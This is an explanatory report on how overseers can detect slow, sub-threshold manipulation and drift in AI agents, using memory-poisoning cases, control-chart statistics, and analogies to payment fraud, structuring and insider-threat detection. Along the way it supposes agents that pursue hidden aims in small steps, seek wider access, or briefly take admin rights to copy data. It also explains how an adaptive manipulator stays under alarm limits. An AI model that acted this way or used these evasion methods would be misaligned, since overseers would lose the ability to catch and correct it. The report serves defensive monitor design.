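# Detecting low-and-slow manipulation that stays below per-event oversight thresholds

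## What low-and-slow manipulation is and why event-by-event review misses it

Low-and-slow manipulation changes what an AI agent does through many small influences, each too slight to set off an alarm. Banks and employers see the same pattern in repeated small thefts. With AI agents, the manipulation may affect money, the agent's memory, or its preferences.

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and the assistant keeps notes between sessions. In January it summarises a web page and notes that supplier A answers support requests within the hour. In February it notes that the finance team likes multi-year contracts, which A offers. In March it records an outage at supplier B. A also had an outage that month, but the assistant saw no page about it. By June the assistant recommends A in eight comparisons out of ten, up from three in January. A reviewer who read each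 note on the day it was written would have approved it.

The case is invented, but Microsoft (2026) described a simpler version. A finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, which puts a hidden instruction into the assistant's memory. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends the vendor named in that instruction. Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in 60 days of email traffic. It counted attempts, whether or not they changed a recommendation. The prompts were crude, and each contained an open command such as "remember", which a keyword search can find. The notes about supplier A contain no command, so that search would miss them.

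### Basic terms

In this report, an agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, often over many sessions. Its overseer consists of the people and programs that review its behaviour and can stop it. The unit of review is an event, such as a message, a tool call, a payment or a write to memory. A per-event threshold is a limit that triggers an alarm only when a single event crosses it. An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its events, in one task or over a longer period. The baseline is the record of accepted behaviour that the overseer compares new behaviour against.

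Low-and-slow manipulation is deliberate influence spread over many events so that none crosses the per-event threshold. Cumulative drift is the total change over many events, whether or not anyone intends it. A monitor measures the drift, and someone then has to work out whether manipulation caused it.

Persistent memory is the stored text or data that an agent carries from one session to later ones. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now a standard component of production agents, which retrieve a few relevant records before each action and use them to plan. An entry can therefore influence an agent long after the entry was reviewed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes entries that re-enter the agent's working context weeks after they were written and affect what it does. Memory poisoning, the placing of false or harmful entries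 in that store, is one way to manipulate an agent, though the supplier case shows that the entries need not be false.

### Three causes of drift

An outsider may be manipulating the agent, such as a vendor (as in Microsoft's findings), a malicious user, or someone who writes the pages the agent reads. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long attacks on agents, gives the example of a shopping agent told to prefer cheap products. Product descriptions that each look harmless can together turn it toward other priorities.

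Or the agent may be pursuing an aim of its own, taking small steps because large ones would draw attention. The supplier assistant might favour A because A's service would give the assistant wider access to the company's systems. OWASP (2025), a security organisation that ranks software risks, lists this danger separately from memory poisoning in its list for AI agents. The entry, "rogue agents", covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

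Distortion can also be unintended, because agents can change the meaning of their notes when they condense and rewrite them. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed stored memories through repeated rounds of rewriting and found that more and more of them shifted the date of an event or turned something planned or uncertain into something that had happened. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so the trend does not prove that rewriting alone was responsible. The effect on later work was clearer. Compared with a correct memory, a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points in the three models tested. In the supplier case, "A plans to cut its prices" becomes "A cut its prices", and the agent bases its recommendations on the altered note.

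The cause of a change matters because outsiders and agents with their own aims can adapt to a detector, while unintended drift cannot. When notes decay through rewriting, some of the changes will eventually be large enough to notice, and a detector that worked on last year's records will probably work on this year's. Someone who wants the change can find out roughly where the threshold lies and stay under it. The attacking program that Jiang and colleagues built already does something close to this. It rewrites its material based on the agent's responses, and for memory attacks a second program judges whether the material is covert enough. A detector's good record on past cases is weak evidence that it will catch such an opponent, so its designer has to assume that the opponent knows the detection rule.

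Session logs often do not show why an agent's behaviour changed, so a designer cannot always choose a detector to suit the cause. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent with manipulated memory and a misaligned agent with clean memory can produce identical logs. In the paper's test, an existing method for tracing failures attributed the harm to the model in all 64 cases where a planted document had caused it. An organisation that trusted such a finding would retrain the model and leave the document in place. Inspecting the memory itself may still reveal the planted entry, but that happens after an alarm. The alarm has to respond to the change whatever its cause, and a designer who cannot tell the causes apart in advance should build for an opponent who adapts.

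### How much single-event review misses

An agent that reads customer records, saves them to a file and emails a summary to the team can leak the records even if no single step looks wrong. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) ran an agent 357 times on 40 short office and technical tasks and compared several monitors on 72 of the runs, 38 of which ended in a violation. A language model that judged each step without memory of the others caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. When it could also see the three latest actions, it caught 57.9% but raised more false flags. A monitor that tracked the most sensitive data the agent had touched and the most powerful tool it had used caught 94.7% of the violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs.

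The experiment is weaker evidence than the large gap suggests. Most of the labels came from the same kind of rule that the winning monitor uses. The labelling rule had no access to the contents of emails, so some of the step-by-step judge's "misses" may have been correct judgements about harmless emails. Task type also largely predicted whether a run would end in a violation. Violations occurred in every communication run, 80% of data-handling runs, and 3 to 4% of runs in the two technical categories. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged only communication and data-handling tasks would catch 180 of 186 violations and wrongly flag 20 of 171 safe runs. It would roughly match the running-record monitor's score without monitoring the agent's actions.

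A better argument comes from arithmetic, and it applies to drift over months as well as to tasks of twenty steps. Suppose each event gets a score. For the supplier assistant, the score could be how much more a recommendation favours A than the baseline predicts. While nothing has changed, the scores are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The per-event alarm is set at 3, three standard deviations above the mean.

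How often does it sound when nothing is wrong? The table in NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* puts the area between 0 and 3 at 0.49865. Half of all scores lie above 0, so the chance that a score exceeds 3 is

0.5 − 0.49865 = 0.00135.

If each event has the same chance p of triggering an alarm, the average wait for the first alarm is 1/p events, a rule that Ontario Tech University's *Statistical quality control* gives for factory control charts. Here p is 0.00135, so the false-alarm interval, the average number of events between alarms when nothing has changed, is about 741. At ten recommendations a week, that is one false alarm about every seventeen months, which any reviewer could tolerate.

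Now let the manipulation take hold, so that every score rises by half a standard deviation and stays there. A score has to exceed its new mean by only 2.5 to reach the threshold, and the chance of that is

0.5 − 0.49379 = 0.00621.

The detection delay, the number of events between the start of a change and the alarm, averages 1/0.00621, or about 161 events. The agent moves by half a unit at each event, so the accumulated shift over that time is 161 × 0.5, or about 80 units. If a unit stands for 1,000 dollars of misdirected spending, the loss before the alarm is about 80,000 dollars over sixteen weeks. In more than a third of cases the alarm has still not sounded after 161 events, and in one case in ten it takes more than 370.

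The same calculation for other shifts gives the following.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm at each event | Average events until an alarm | Accumulated shift by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00135 | 741 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.00298 | 336 | 83.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.00621 | 161 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 0.02275 | 44 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 0.15866 | 6 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.0 |

A manipulator who moves the agent by half a deviation gets thirteen times as far before the alarm as one who moves it by three. (Textbooks often give 370 and 155 events where this table has 741 and 161. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on industrial quality control, does so because its alarm sounds for very low scores as well as very high ones.)

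A manipulator who adapts can do even better than the table shows, since it assumes the same shift on every event. If the manipulator can guess the scores and holds back whenever one is already above 2.5, the manipulation causes no alarms. The overseer then gets only false alarms, the first after 741 events on average, by which time the accumulated shift is nearly 370.

Even when an alarm sounds, it may not help much. The reviewer sees one recommendation with a score slightly above 3, finds it a little generous to A, and closes the case. Nothing in that event reveals the 160 before it. An alarm at any given event is about 4.6 times as likely with the shift as without it (0.00621 against 0.00135), but where manipulation is rare, most alarms will still be false.

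*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) defines an alarm as the first time t at which a statistic W, computed from all the scores Z₁ to Z_t, exceeds a limit b. Per-event review is the special case in which W is just the latest score, so 200 earlier scores averaging 0.5 have no effect on whether it raises an alarm. Xie proposes taking the trajectory as the unit of analysis and asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" instead of whether one answer is good.

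### Why a lower threshold floods the reviewers

Lowering the threshold catches the manipulation sooner but causes more false alarms. At 2 instead of 3, the half-deviation shift triggers an alarm with probability 0.0668, or about once in 15 events, and the accumulated shift by then is about 7.5 instead of 80. The chance of a false alarm rises to 0.02275, or one event in 44, which is seventeen times as many as before. Each alarm is also weaker evidence of a shift, since it is now only 2.9 times as likely with the shift as without.

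This is manageable for one assistant that makes ten recommendations a week. For a company whose agents produce 200,000 events a day, a threshold of 3 yields 270 false alarms daily and a threshold of 2 yields 4,550. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts who took no breaks. A seller of security tools sponsored the paper, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The survey it draws on found that nearly half of all alerts in security operations centres go uninvestigated.

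Reviewers who look at every prompt become less careful over time. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone proves little. A test with planted dangerous commands provides better evidence. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and their rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, with no such decline. A machine reviewer can therefore handle the volume of prompts, and is clearly better at stopping commands that are dangerous in themselves. But it would not help with the notes about supplier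 A if it also reviewed them one at a time.

Judging events in small batches is of limited help. In a worked example from Ontario Tech University, the mean shifts by half a standard deviation and the chart plots averages of four observations. Detecting the shift takes an average of 43.9 samples, or about 176 observations. This is no quicker than testing observations one at a time, although false alarms become rarer. The overseer has to accumulate evidence over a much longer run of events.

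### The order of the work

Building such a monitor requires several decisions. The overseer first chooses a total to watch, such as the share of spending that goes to A. Events belong in the same total only if they have a common source, so the overseer must then link January's web page to whatever was behind the February and March notes. Next, the overseer needs a rule for adding up weak evidence. The standard tool is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a running total of evidence above a fixed allowance. The scores it adds up must be measured against a baseline, which a patient manipulator may try to shift along with the agent's behavior. Even a good rule takes time to raise an alarm, so a separate limit must cap what the agent can lose or change before then.

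The agent's persistent memory and its preferences both need direct inspection, because changes can persist in either. Preference drift is a lasting change in what the agent chooses when given the same options. Someone then has to investigate the monitor's alarms and test whether it would have raised an alarm at all.

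## Choosing the total to watch: small thefts, bank reporting rules and accounting errors

An overseer who sets up a total must choose what it counts, what period it covers and whose events it combines. A wrong choice on any of these can completely hide a large change. Fraud cases are good examples because investigators have counted the money.

### Thefts too small to notice

In March 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, asked a court in Illinois to stop a scheme run through API Trade and 15 other companies. According to *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), the operators had put more than $10 million of unauthorised charges on over 1.3 million payment cards since at least 2006. They made the charges through more than 100 fake merchants. Each charge was between 20 cents and $10, and the operators generally charged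 a card only once. At least 14 people in the US, recruited by spam email, had formed the 16 companies, whose bank accounts received the money before it went abroad. The FTC argued that the operators kept the charges small to avoid being noticed by cardholders or caught by the card companies' fraud checks. This kind of theft is called salami fraud because each theft is like a thin slice.

Would a running total have caught it? That depends on whose total. Using the FTC's minimum figures, the same charges average out as follows.

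| Total kept for each | How many | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Card | 1.3 million | $7.70 |
| Fake merchant | 100 | $100,000 |
| Receiving company | 16 | $625,000 |
| Whole scheme | 1 | $10 million |

A bank that added up the suspicious charges on each card would have learned nothing by waiting, since most cards had only one.

Complaints brought the scheme to light. More than 1,000 people wrote to the FTC, or about one for every 1,300 cards. In January 2009, fourteen months before the FTC went to court, a newspaper reported that complaint boards were full of people puzzled by a charge of about 25 cents. The agency also had a sworn statement from a security manager at a card processor. The court froze the defendants' assets while the case was pending, though the FTC pointed out that its legal complaint was not a finding that anyone broke the law. An overseer of AI agents can't rely on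 complaints from victims in the same way, because a company that gets slightly worse advice about cloud suppliers sees no odd charge to ask about.

Michael Largent, a 22-year-old Californian, took even smaller sums. Brokers test a new customer's bank account by depositing a tiny amount, in this case between one cent and $2. Largent wrote a program to collect these deposits, and between November 2007 and May 2008 it opened or tried to open more than 58,000 brokerage accounts. According to the indictment, which prosecutors announced in *Plumas Lake Man Charged with Computer Fraud* (2008), he obtained or tried to obtain more than $50,000, which is less than a dollar per account. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California reported in *Plumas Lake Man Sentenced to One Year and Three Months in Prison* (2009) that the judge also ordered him to repay $200,073.44.

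Two of the brokers, E*Trade and Charles Schwab, noticed independently and went to the authorities. His false names included cartoon characters such as Hank Hill. According to Finextra's *Payments scam nets fraudster $50,000 from online brokers*, identity checks flagged more than 5,000 Schwab accounts with bogus details, and over 11,000 accounts in one name came from the same five internet addresses. So it seems to have been the careless disguise that gave him away, rather than the money. Had he used plausible names, the brokers would have needed a total for each internet address or for each bank account that received the deposits. (Employers looking for insider fraud have to do the same kind of linking.)

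Overseers often watch a rate instead of a total, and a manipulator can dilute a rate. Banks look at the share of a company's debits that are returned unpaid or disputed, because a high return rate suggests that customers never agreed to pay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Role in Scheme to Steal Money* describes how Theodore Sapperstein and his partners diluted this rate by running large numbers of tiny sham debits against accounts they controlled, knowing that none would be returned. Sapperstein admitted that he could have foreseen losses of more than $1.5 million. An earlier indictment of 14 people, announced in *Network of Transnational Fraudsters Indicted for Racketeering in Scheme to Steal Millions*, also alleges the use of sham debits to lower return rates.

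If 150 of a company's 1,000 debits are returned, its return rate is 15%. Adding 4,000 sham debits that aren't returned lowers the rate to 3%, but the number of returns is still 150. The supplier assistant's recommendations can be diluted in the same way. It recommends A in eight of ten comparisons, but if someone has it run 30 more trivial comparisons that B wins, A's share falls to 20% while A keeps the large contracts. The overseer should therefore track the dollars that go to A as well as A's share of recommendations.

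### What banks have to add up

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN. Without a rule for combining transactions, a customer could easily avoid this by splitting $12,000 into two deposits of $6,000. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, all of a bank's branches count as one bank. Several transactions count as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, comes to more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits made over a weekend count towards the next business day.

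Cash in and cash out have separate totals, so a customer can't offset a large deposit with a large withdrawal. Whether transactions must be combined also depends on what the bank knows. In one FinCEN ruling, two representatives of a licensed business each handled one transaction, and neither knew of the other's. The business knew of both, so it had to combine them and file the report. A company whose AI agents split a task among themselves is in a similar position. The total may not appear in any single agent's log, so whoever can see all the logs should calculate it.

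It can be hard to say who counts as one person. In another case put to FinCEN, a bank customer was the main owner of three businesses. If one account ran short, money from the others covered it, and a single account paid the employees of all three. Although the businesses are three customers on paper, their money moves as if they were one.

The weak point is the one-day window. Someone who deposits $9,900 every business day never triggers the cash report, yet deposits almost $2.5 million in a year of 250 business days. A longer window only reduces that total. With a limit of $50,000 a month, the same person could still deposit nearly $600,000 a year without being reported. Anyone who knows the limit and the window can work out the fastest rate that avoids a report.

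For this reason banks have a second duty, which FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) sets out. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that someone designed them to avoid the cash report. Such avoidance is called structuring, and it is a crime in itself. The definition has no fixed time window and covers any amount of cash, on one or more days, at one or more institutions. However, the bank needs some indication of purpose, and transactions close to $10,000 are not enough on their own.

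### What pattern-matching cost the innocent

Investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, used such patterns to seize money. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, took a random sample of the seizures from 2012 to 2014. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) covers 278 cases in which the auditors could tell whether the money had a legal source. The source was legal in 252 of them (91%), and most of that money came from cash-heavy businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations. Investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231 there was no evidence of any crime except the alleged structuring, and the government kept $17.1 million.

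The pattern was quite good at finding people who deliberately stayed under the limit. TIGTA read the records of 229 interviews, and in 166 of them the owner admitted to doing so. Some did it because their insurance policies restricted how much cash they could handle, and others because they wanted to avoid bank fees or the trouble of filling in a form. The reporting rule exists to help catch criminals, but deliberately staying under the limit was poor evidence that someone was a criminal.

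Most owners had no chance to explain themselves before the seizure, because 210 of the 229 interviews took place afterwards. TIGTA judged that 54 owners had given reasonable explanations tied to their business or insurance, and in 43 of those cases it found no evidence that investigators had considered them. Some of the investigators' own paperwork also cast doubt on whether the owners were trying to avoid reports. In 87 of 235 sets of documents, the bank had combined same-day transactions and filed a cash report anyway. In 68, the customer had made some transactions above $10,000, which would be odd for someone trying to avoid reports.

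The 91% is not the pattern's false-alarm rate, because TIGTA sampled seizures rather than everyone whose deposits looked suspicious. Some prosecutors also favoured quick seizures that ended in a settlement, which may have drawn investigators towards legal businesses. The IRS correctly objected that the law doesn't require the money to have an illegal source, but that doesn't tell an overseer whether the pattern points to harm. The IRS had already stopped most seizures of legally earned money in October 2014, and it later wrote to about 1,860 owners to explain how to ask for their money back.

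An agent that makes five $95 purchases under a $100 approval limit might be avoiding review. It might also have been told not to bother the manager with small items, or the vendor might sell in $95 packs. The overseer should find out which before taking away the agent's access, and can hold the sixth purchase in the meantime.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was working on higher reporting thresholds that depend on how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The change is meant to reduce the burden on community banks, and it would probably spare many honest customers as well. Copying it for AI agents without other safeguards would be a mistake, because a patient manipulator can behave well for a year to earn the looser limit.

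### One error, two sizes

Accountants meet the same problem even when nobody is stealing. Suppose a company overstates an expense by $20 a year for five years, leaving a liability on its balance sheet $100 too high. Each year it has to judge whether the error is material, meaning large enough to influence a reasonable person who relies on the accounts. In the fifth year, it could measure the error as the $20 added that year or the $100 accumulated on the balance sheet.

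Under the "rollover" method, the error is $20, the amount that arose that year. Under the "iron curtain" method, it is $100, the amount still on the balance sheet at the end of the year. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), the staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, tell companies to use both methods and to adjust the accounts if either gives a material figure.

If Dₜ is the error on the balance sheet at the end of year t, the iron curtain method measures Dₜ and the rollover method measures Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁. These are the figures for the example.

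| Year | Rollover: change in the error | Iron curtain: error at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 5, left uncorrected | 20 | 100 |
| 5, fully corrected | −80 | 0 |

For simplicity, this example treats anything over $50 as material. If the company leaves the error alone, it passes the rollover test in all five years but fails the iron curtain test in year three.

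The rollover figure is sometimes larger than the iron curtain figure. In the bulletin's other example, a company recorded $110 of this year's sales in last year's accounts, then recorded $50 of next year's sales in this year's. The iron curtain figure is $50, the error remaining at the end of this year. The rollover figure is $60, because this year's revenue is missing $110 and includes an extra $50. If the limit were $55, only the rollover test would detect the misstatement.

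A company that corrects the whole error in year five understates that year's expense by $80 (the −80 in the table), four times the error it had been making each year. The SEC's staff knew of companies that had concluded from this that they should leave the wrong figure on the balance sheet permanently. The staff said companies should correct the earlier years' accounts when a one-year correction would itself be material.

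For an AI agent, the rollover test compares its current state with its state at the last review, and the iron curtain test compares it with the state the overseer originally approved. The supplier assistant went from recommending A three times in ten in January to eight times in ten in June. If the rate rose evenly, each monthly review would have shown a change of one recommendation in ten, and only a comparison with January would have shown the full change of five. That comparison is possible only if someone kept the January record.

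Comparing an agent with its approved state can also fail. If an agent obtains administrator access on the 3rd of the month, copies the customer file and gives up the access on the 5th, a comparison on the 30th shows no change. A monitor that checks only recent changes could miss an agent's drift and then raise an alarm at the repair, because restoring a badly drifted agent in one step may be the largest single change in its history.

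### How long the window should be

Windows that start at fixed times let an agent split its spending across a boundary. Under a limit of $10,000 per calendar day, an agent could spend $9,900 just before midnight and $9,900 just after. A rolling window, which always covers the latest 24 hours, would count both amounts together and takes little extra work. It would still miss someone who stays below the limit for months.

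The length of the window also determines how small a shift the overseer can detect. Take the scores used earlier for the supplier assistant. Because they are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of n of them has a standard deviation of √n. A lasting shift of δ adds nδ to the sum. If the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds three of its own standard deviations, the expected sum reaches the limit when

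nδ = 3√n, or n = 9/δ².

With a window of that length, the first full window after the change has an even chance of raising the alarm.

| Lasting shift δ | Window length n | Weeks at ten events a week | Accumulated shift over the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 144 | 14.4 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 90 | 90 |

A shift of half a standard deviation accumulates to 18 units, compared with an average of about 80 when the overseer tests events one at a time. Halving the shift makes the required window four times as long.

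A very long window can hide short bursts. Ten events each shifted by one standard deviation add 10 to the sum. The alarm limit for a 900-event window is 90, so the burst is too small to stand out from ordinary variation. In a nine-event window the burst adds 9, which equals that window's limit. An overseer who wants to catch both bursts and slow drift needs at least two windows, and has to accept some extra false alarms from the second.

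An agent can't evade a total that never resets by waiting for a new period to begin, but such a total suits only things that ordinary work doesn't increase. An agent should never send customers' passwords outside the company, so the overseer can count every password sent since the first day. Total payments grow in the normal course of business, so even an honest agent will eventually reach any lifetime limit. For payments, the overseer has to add up only the excess over what it expected.

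### Totals for an AI agent

The table gives a starting point for five things that an overseer may want to watch.

| What may change | What to total | Whose total | Can the total fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money moved | Dollars paid out, without subtracting refunds | Final recipient | No |
| Permissions gained | Permissions beyond the approved list | The agent and any agents it starts | Yes, so also record every permission it has ever held |
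| Data disclosed | Different records or fields sent out | Recipient | No |
| Memory changed | Entries that differ from the approved copy | Source of the entries | Yes |
| Distance from original instructions | Difference between current and approved behaviour on the same test cases | The agent, for each task | Yes |

The fraud and accounting methods carry over better to money than to the other rows of the table. Five payments of $20 make $100 in any order, and the money has to arrive somewhere, which gives investigators a trail.

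Some permissions may be risky only in combination. Access to customer records may be harmless if an agent can't send anything outside the company, and the ability to email outsiders may be harmless if it can't read the records. An agent with both permissions can leak the records, and counting its permissions doesn't capture that risk. The running-record monitor in the office-task experiment described earlier judged data and tools together instead of adding up a total.

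When monitoring data disclosures, the overseer has to record what each recipient already has, because a count of messages would overstate repeated disclosures and understate combined ones. Sending the same address to the same person twice discloses nothing new, but a postcode, a date of birth and a job title sent in three separate messages may together identify someone whom none of them would identify alone.

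Changes of meaning are the hardest to total. Replacing "A plans to cut its prices" with "A cut its prices" removes only two words, but it could decide who wins a contract. Correcting a misspelt supplier name in 200 notes changes far more text without changing what the notes mean. Counting changed entries will detect a large number of new notes but miss a single important edit.

Distances between instructions don't add up like money either. Suppose an agent's working summary of its task goes from "choose the cheapest adequate supplier" to "choose the best value", then to "choose the best value over several years", and finally to "choose a supplier we can depend on for years". Each version is a fair paraphrase of the one before, but price has disappeared by the end. For any true measure of distance d between versions v₀ to vₙ,

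d(v₀, vₙ) ≤ d(v₀, v₁) + d(v₁, v₂) + … + d(vₙ₋₁, vₙ).

The sum of the steps is therefore an upper limit on the overall change. If an agent alternates between two phrasings, the sum grows large while the text changes little overall. Comparing the latest version with the first avoids this problem if the measure reflects meaning. A measure based on shared words may barely change when "not" is added to a sentence, even though that can reverse its meaning.

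Accountants also know that the right amount of error is zero, whereas an overseer usually wants an agent to change somewhat. An assistant becomes more useful as it learns the finance team's real preferences, for example. So an agent's distance from its original instructions can't be treated as a loss the way missing money can. Totals of money and disclosed data are reliable enough for a hard limit. A high total of changes to memory or instructions is better used to decide which agents a person should examine first.

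## Linking small events to one source: methods from insider-threat detection

A running total helps only if the overseer attributes each event to the right source. Employers have the same difficulty with staff who steal, because these employees use the same accounts and systems for theft as for their honest work.

### How long employee fraud lasts

CERT, Carnegie Mellon University's computer security research centre, studied such thefts using US Secret Service case files. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) describes 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, mostly against financial firms. Courts found all but one of the insiders guilty. In the 47 insider cases with known dates, on average, the employee had worked for the victim for over five years before starting to steal, and the victim took almost 32 months to find out.

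The study's first finding is that "low and slow" criminals did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The second part is true by definition, since the study sorted the frauds by how long they lasted. The evidence on damage is weak. Frauds shorter than 32 months cost $382,750 on average and the rest cost $479,000, or 25% more, but the study reports no "definitive correlation" between length and loss. Its largest fraud, at $28 million, can't be in either average, because it alone would bring the average for a group of 40 to at least $700,000. Including it would have greatly widened the gap or reversed it, depending on which group it belonged to.

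The study is more useful on how the long frauds worked. Each fraud with a known number of thefts involved at least 18. The average was 132, or 58 excluding one employee who stole 756 times in 47 months. Dividing $479,000 by either average gives an amount per theft below $10,000, the study's example of a sum that needs a manager's approval. One accountant put a fake employee on the payroll of a staffing agency that her supervisor owned and collected the wages for six years. She took over $100,000, or about $1,400 a month. The supervisor discovered the missing cash only while preparing to buy a house.

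Audits exposed 41% of the frauds whose means of discovery was recorded in the files. Customers' complaints or colleagues' suspicions exposed another 39%, and fraud-detection software exposed 6%, or about three cases.

Logs were more useful once somebody knew what to look for. A bank branch manager gave an identity thief the details of 25 customers over three months, and the thief's helpers withdrew $228,000. After customers reported the problem, investigators traced it to the manager through the log of who had opened which records. Opening a customer's record was part of his job, so no single entry would have looked wrong, but investigators could use the 25 names to pick out his entries from everyone else's.

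*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months. This doesn't show that detection has improved since the older CERT study, which gave a mean and covered mostly prosecuted cases. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. In each duration band up to four years, the median loss divided by the band's longest duration is roughly $7,000 to $9,000 a month, so longer frauds in this range cost more mainly because they went on longer. Beyond four years the monthly loss seems to be higher, possibly because owners and executives steal faster than other staff and their frauds also last longer.

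Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and over half of the tips came from employees. Automated monitoring of transactions or data uncovered 3%. The frauds it caught had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for those found through tips, though this may be because software catches the kinds of fraud that show up early. An AI agent has no colleagues who might become suspicious, so its overseer has to learn more from the logs than most employers do.

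### From separate logs to a risk score

The usual method, user and entity behaviour analytics, covers machines and accounts as well as people. It starts by joining logs. An employee may appear as a badge number at the door, a user name on a laptop and an address in the email system. The analyst matches these identifiers to one person and puts the events in chronological order.

The next step is to build a daily profile of each person from counts and ratios. It might include the number of files they copied to removable drives, the number of computers they logged on to, and the share of their file activity that involved a removable drive.

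The software then compares a person's activity each day with their activity on other days and with that of colleagues in similar jobs on the same day. Suppose an engineer who usually copies five files a day copies 60. If the whole department did the same because it was moving office, the comparison with colleagues would show that the jump wasn't specific to the engineer. Someone who has been stealing files since their first week may stand out only in the comparison with colleagues, because the theft is part of their own normal record.

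Finally, the software combines weak indicators into a risk score. If three indicators each appear on 5% of ordinary days and are independent, all three appear together on one ordinary day in 8,000. In practice, indicators are rarely independent. Someone who stays late to finish a project, for example, may print more, copy more files and send more email. Multiplying the chances would make that person look far more suspicious than they are.

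One way to address this is to train a program to recognize which combinations of activity counts are ordinary. The analyst creates fake days by drawing each count separately from the real data, so a fake day might pair one person's printing with another's logins. The program learns to tell real days from fake ones, then gives a new day a high score if its combination of counts looks more like the fakes.

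### A test on real employees

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a test of these methods in its ADAMS programme. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the test, which covered the computer use of about 5,500 people at an undisclosed company, at roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. A separate team, led by CERT, planted invented crimes in some of the records. In the main one, three colleagues conspire over chat and email to steal company secrets and start a rival firm. The researchers testing the methods learned which records were false only after submitting their results.

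Comparing people with their own other days worked best. Accuracy here is the chance that a detector ranks a planted day above an innocent one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Weak indicators also mattered a great deal. The fake-day method scored 0.970 with all 83 counts and ratios, but only 0.793 without the 29 that varied least from day to day, which an analyst might have discarded as useless.

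The September data contained 98 planted days. An investigator who started at the top of the list would have found fewer of them there than the high score of 0.970 suggests. Two of the detectors ranked the planted days as follows:

| Detector | Accuracy score | Planted days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-day method, each person compared with own days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
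| Detector built for a leader recruiting others to steal secrets | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The month contained roughly 130,000 person-days of activity, so even at 0.970 about 3,900 innocent days rank above the average planted one. The specialised detector did much better near the top of the ranking because it looked for a scheme close to the planted one, but it almost completely missed half of the planted days. A team with time for 500 checks would still prefer this detector if the team had guessed the right scheme.

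Ranking each day against the same person's other days in the period worked well, but the result is less encouraging for slow manipulation, because someone who stole a little every day would have no unusual day. Profiles that update themselves have a similar weakness. Hoping to make such masking harder, the researchers also tried a detector that followed people over several time scales. It scored 0.849 in one month and 0.502, no better than chance, in the other.

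The planted crimes came from case studies of known insiders, but the team had to invent the details. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues) describes building such tests from fictional narratives. The ADAMS researchers also assumed that every real employee was innocent, so finding a real thief would have lowered a detector's score. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues) later reported that a combination of detectors found many kinds of planted crime over eight months, including kinds its developers had not thought of. The frauds in the CERT study went undetected for four times as long on average.

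### The trouble with invented employees

Few companies will share records of their staff's activity, so many researchers use artificial data that CERT helped to create for ADAMS. The data imitates a large organisation's logs over 500 days. Glasser and Lindauer (2013), who produced it, describe its limits in *Bridging the Gap*. They had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the settings ad hoc. The artificial logs were cleaner than real ones and contained only a few distinct threats. They explain that such data can test whether software finds the heaviest 0.1% of USB-drive users, for example, but can't show whether those people are more likely to be thieves.

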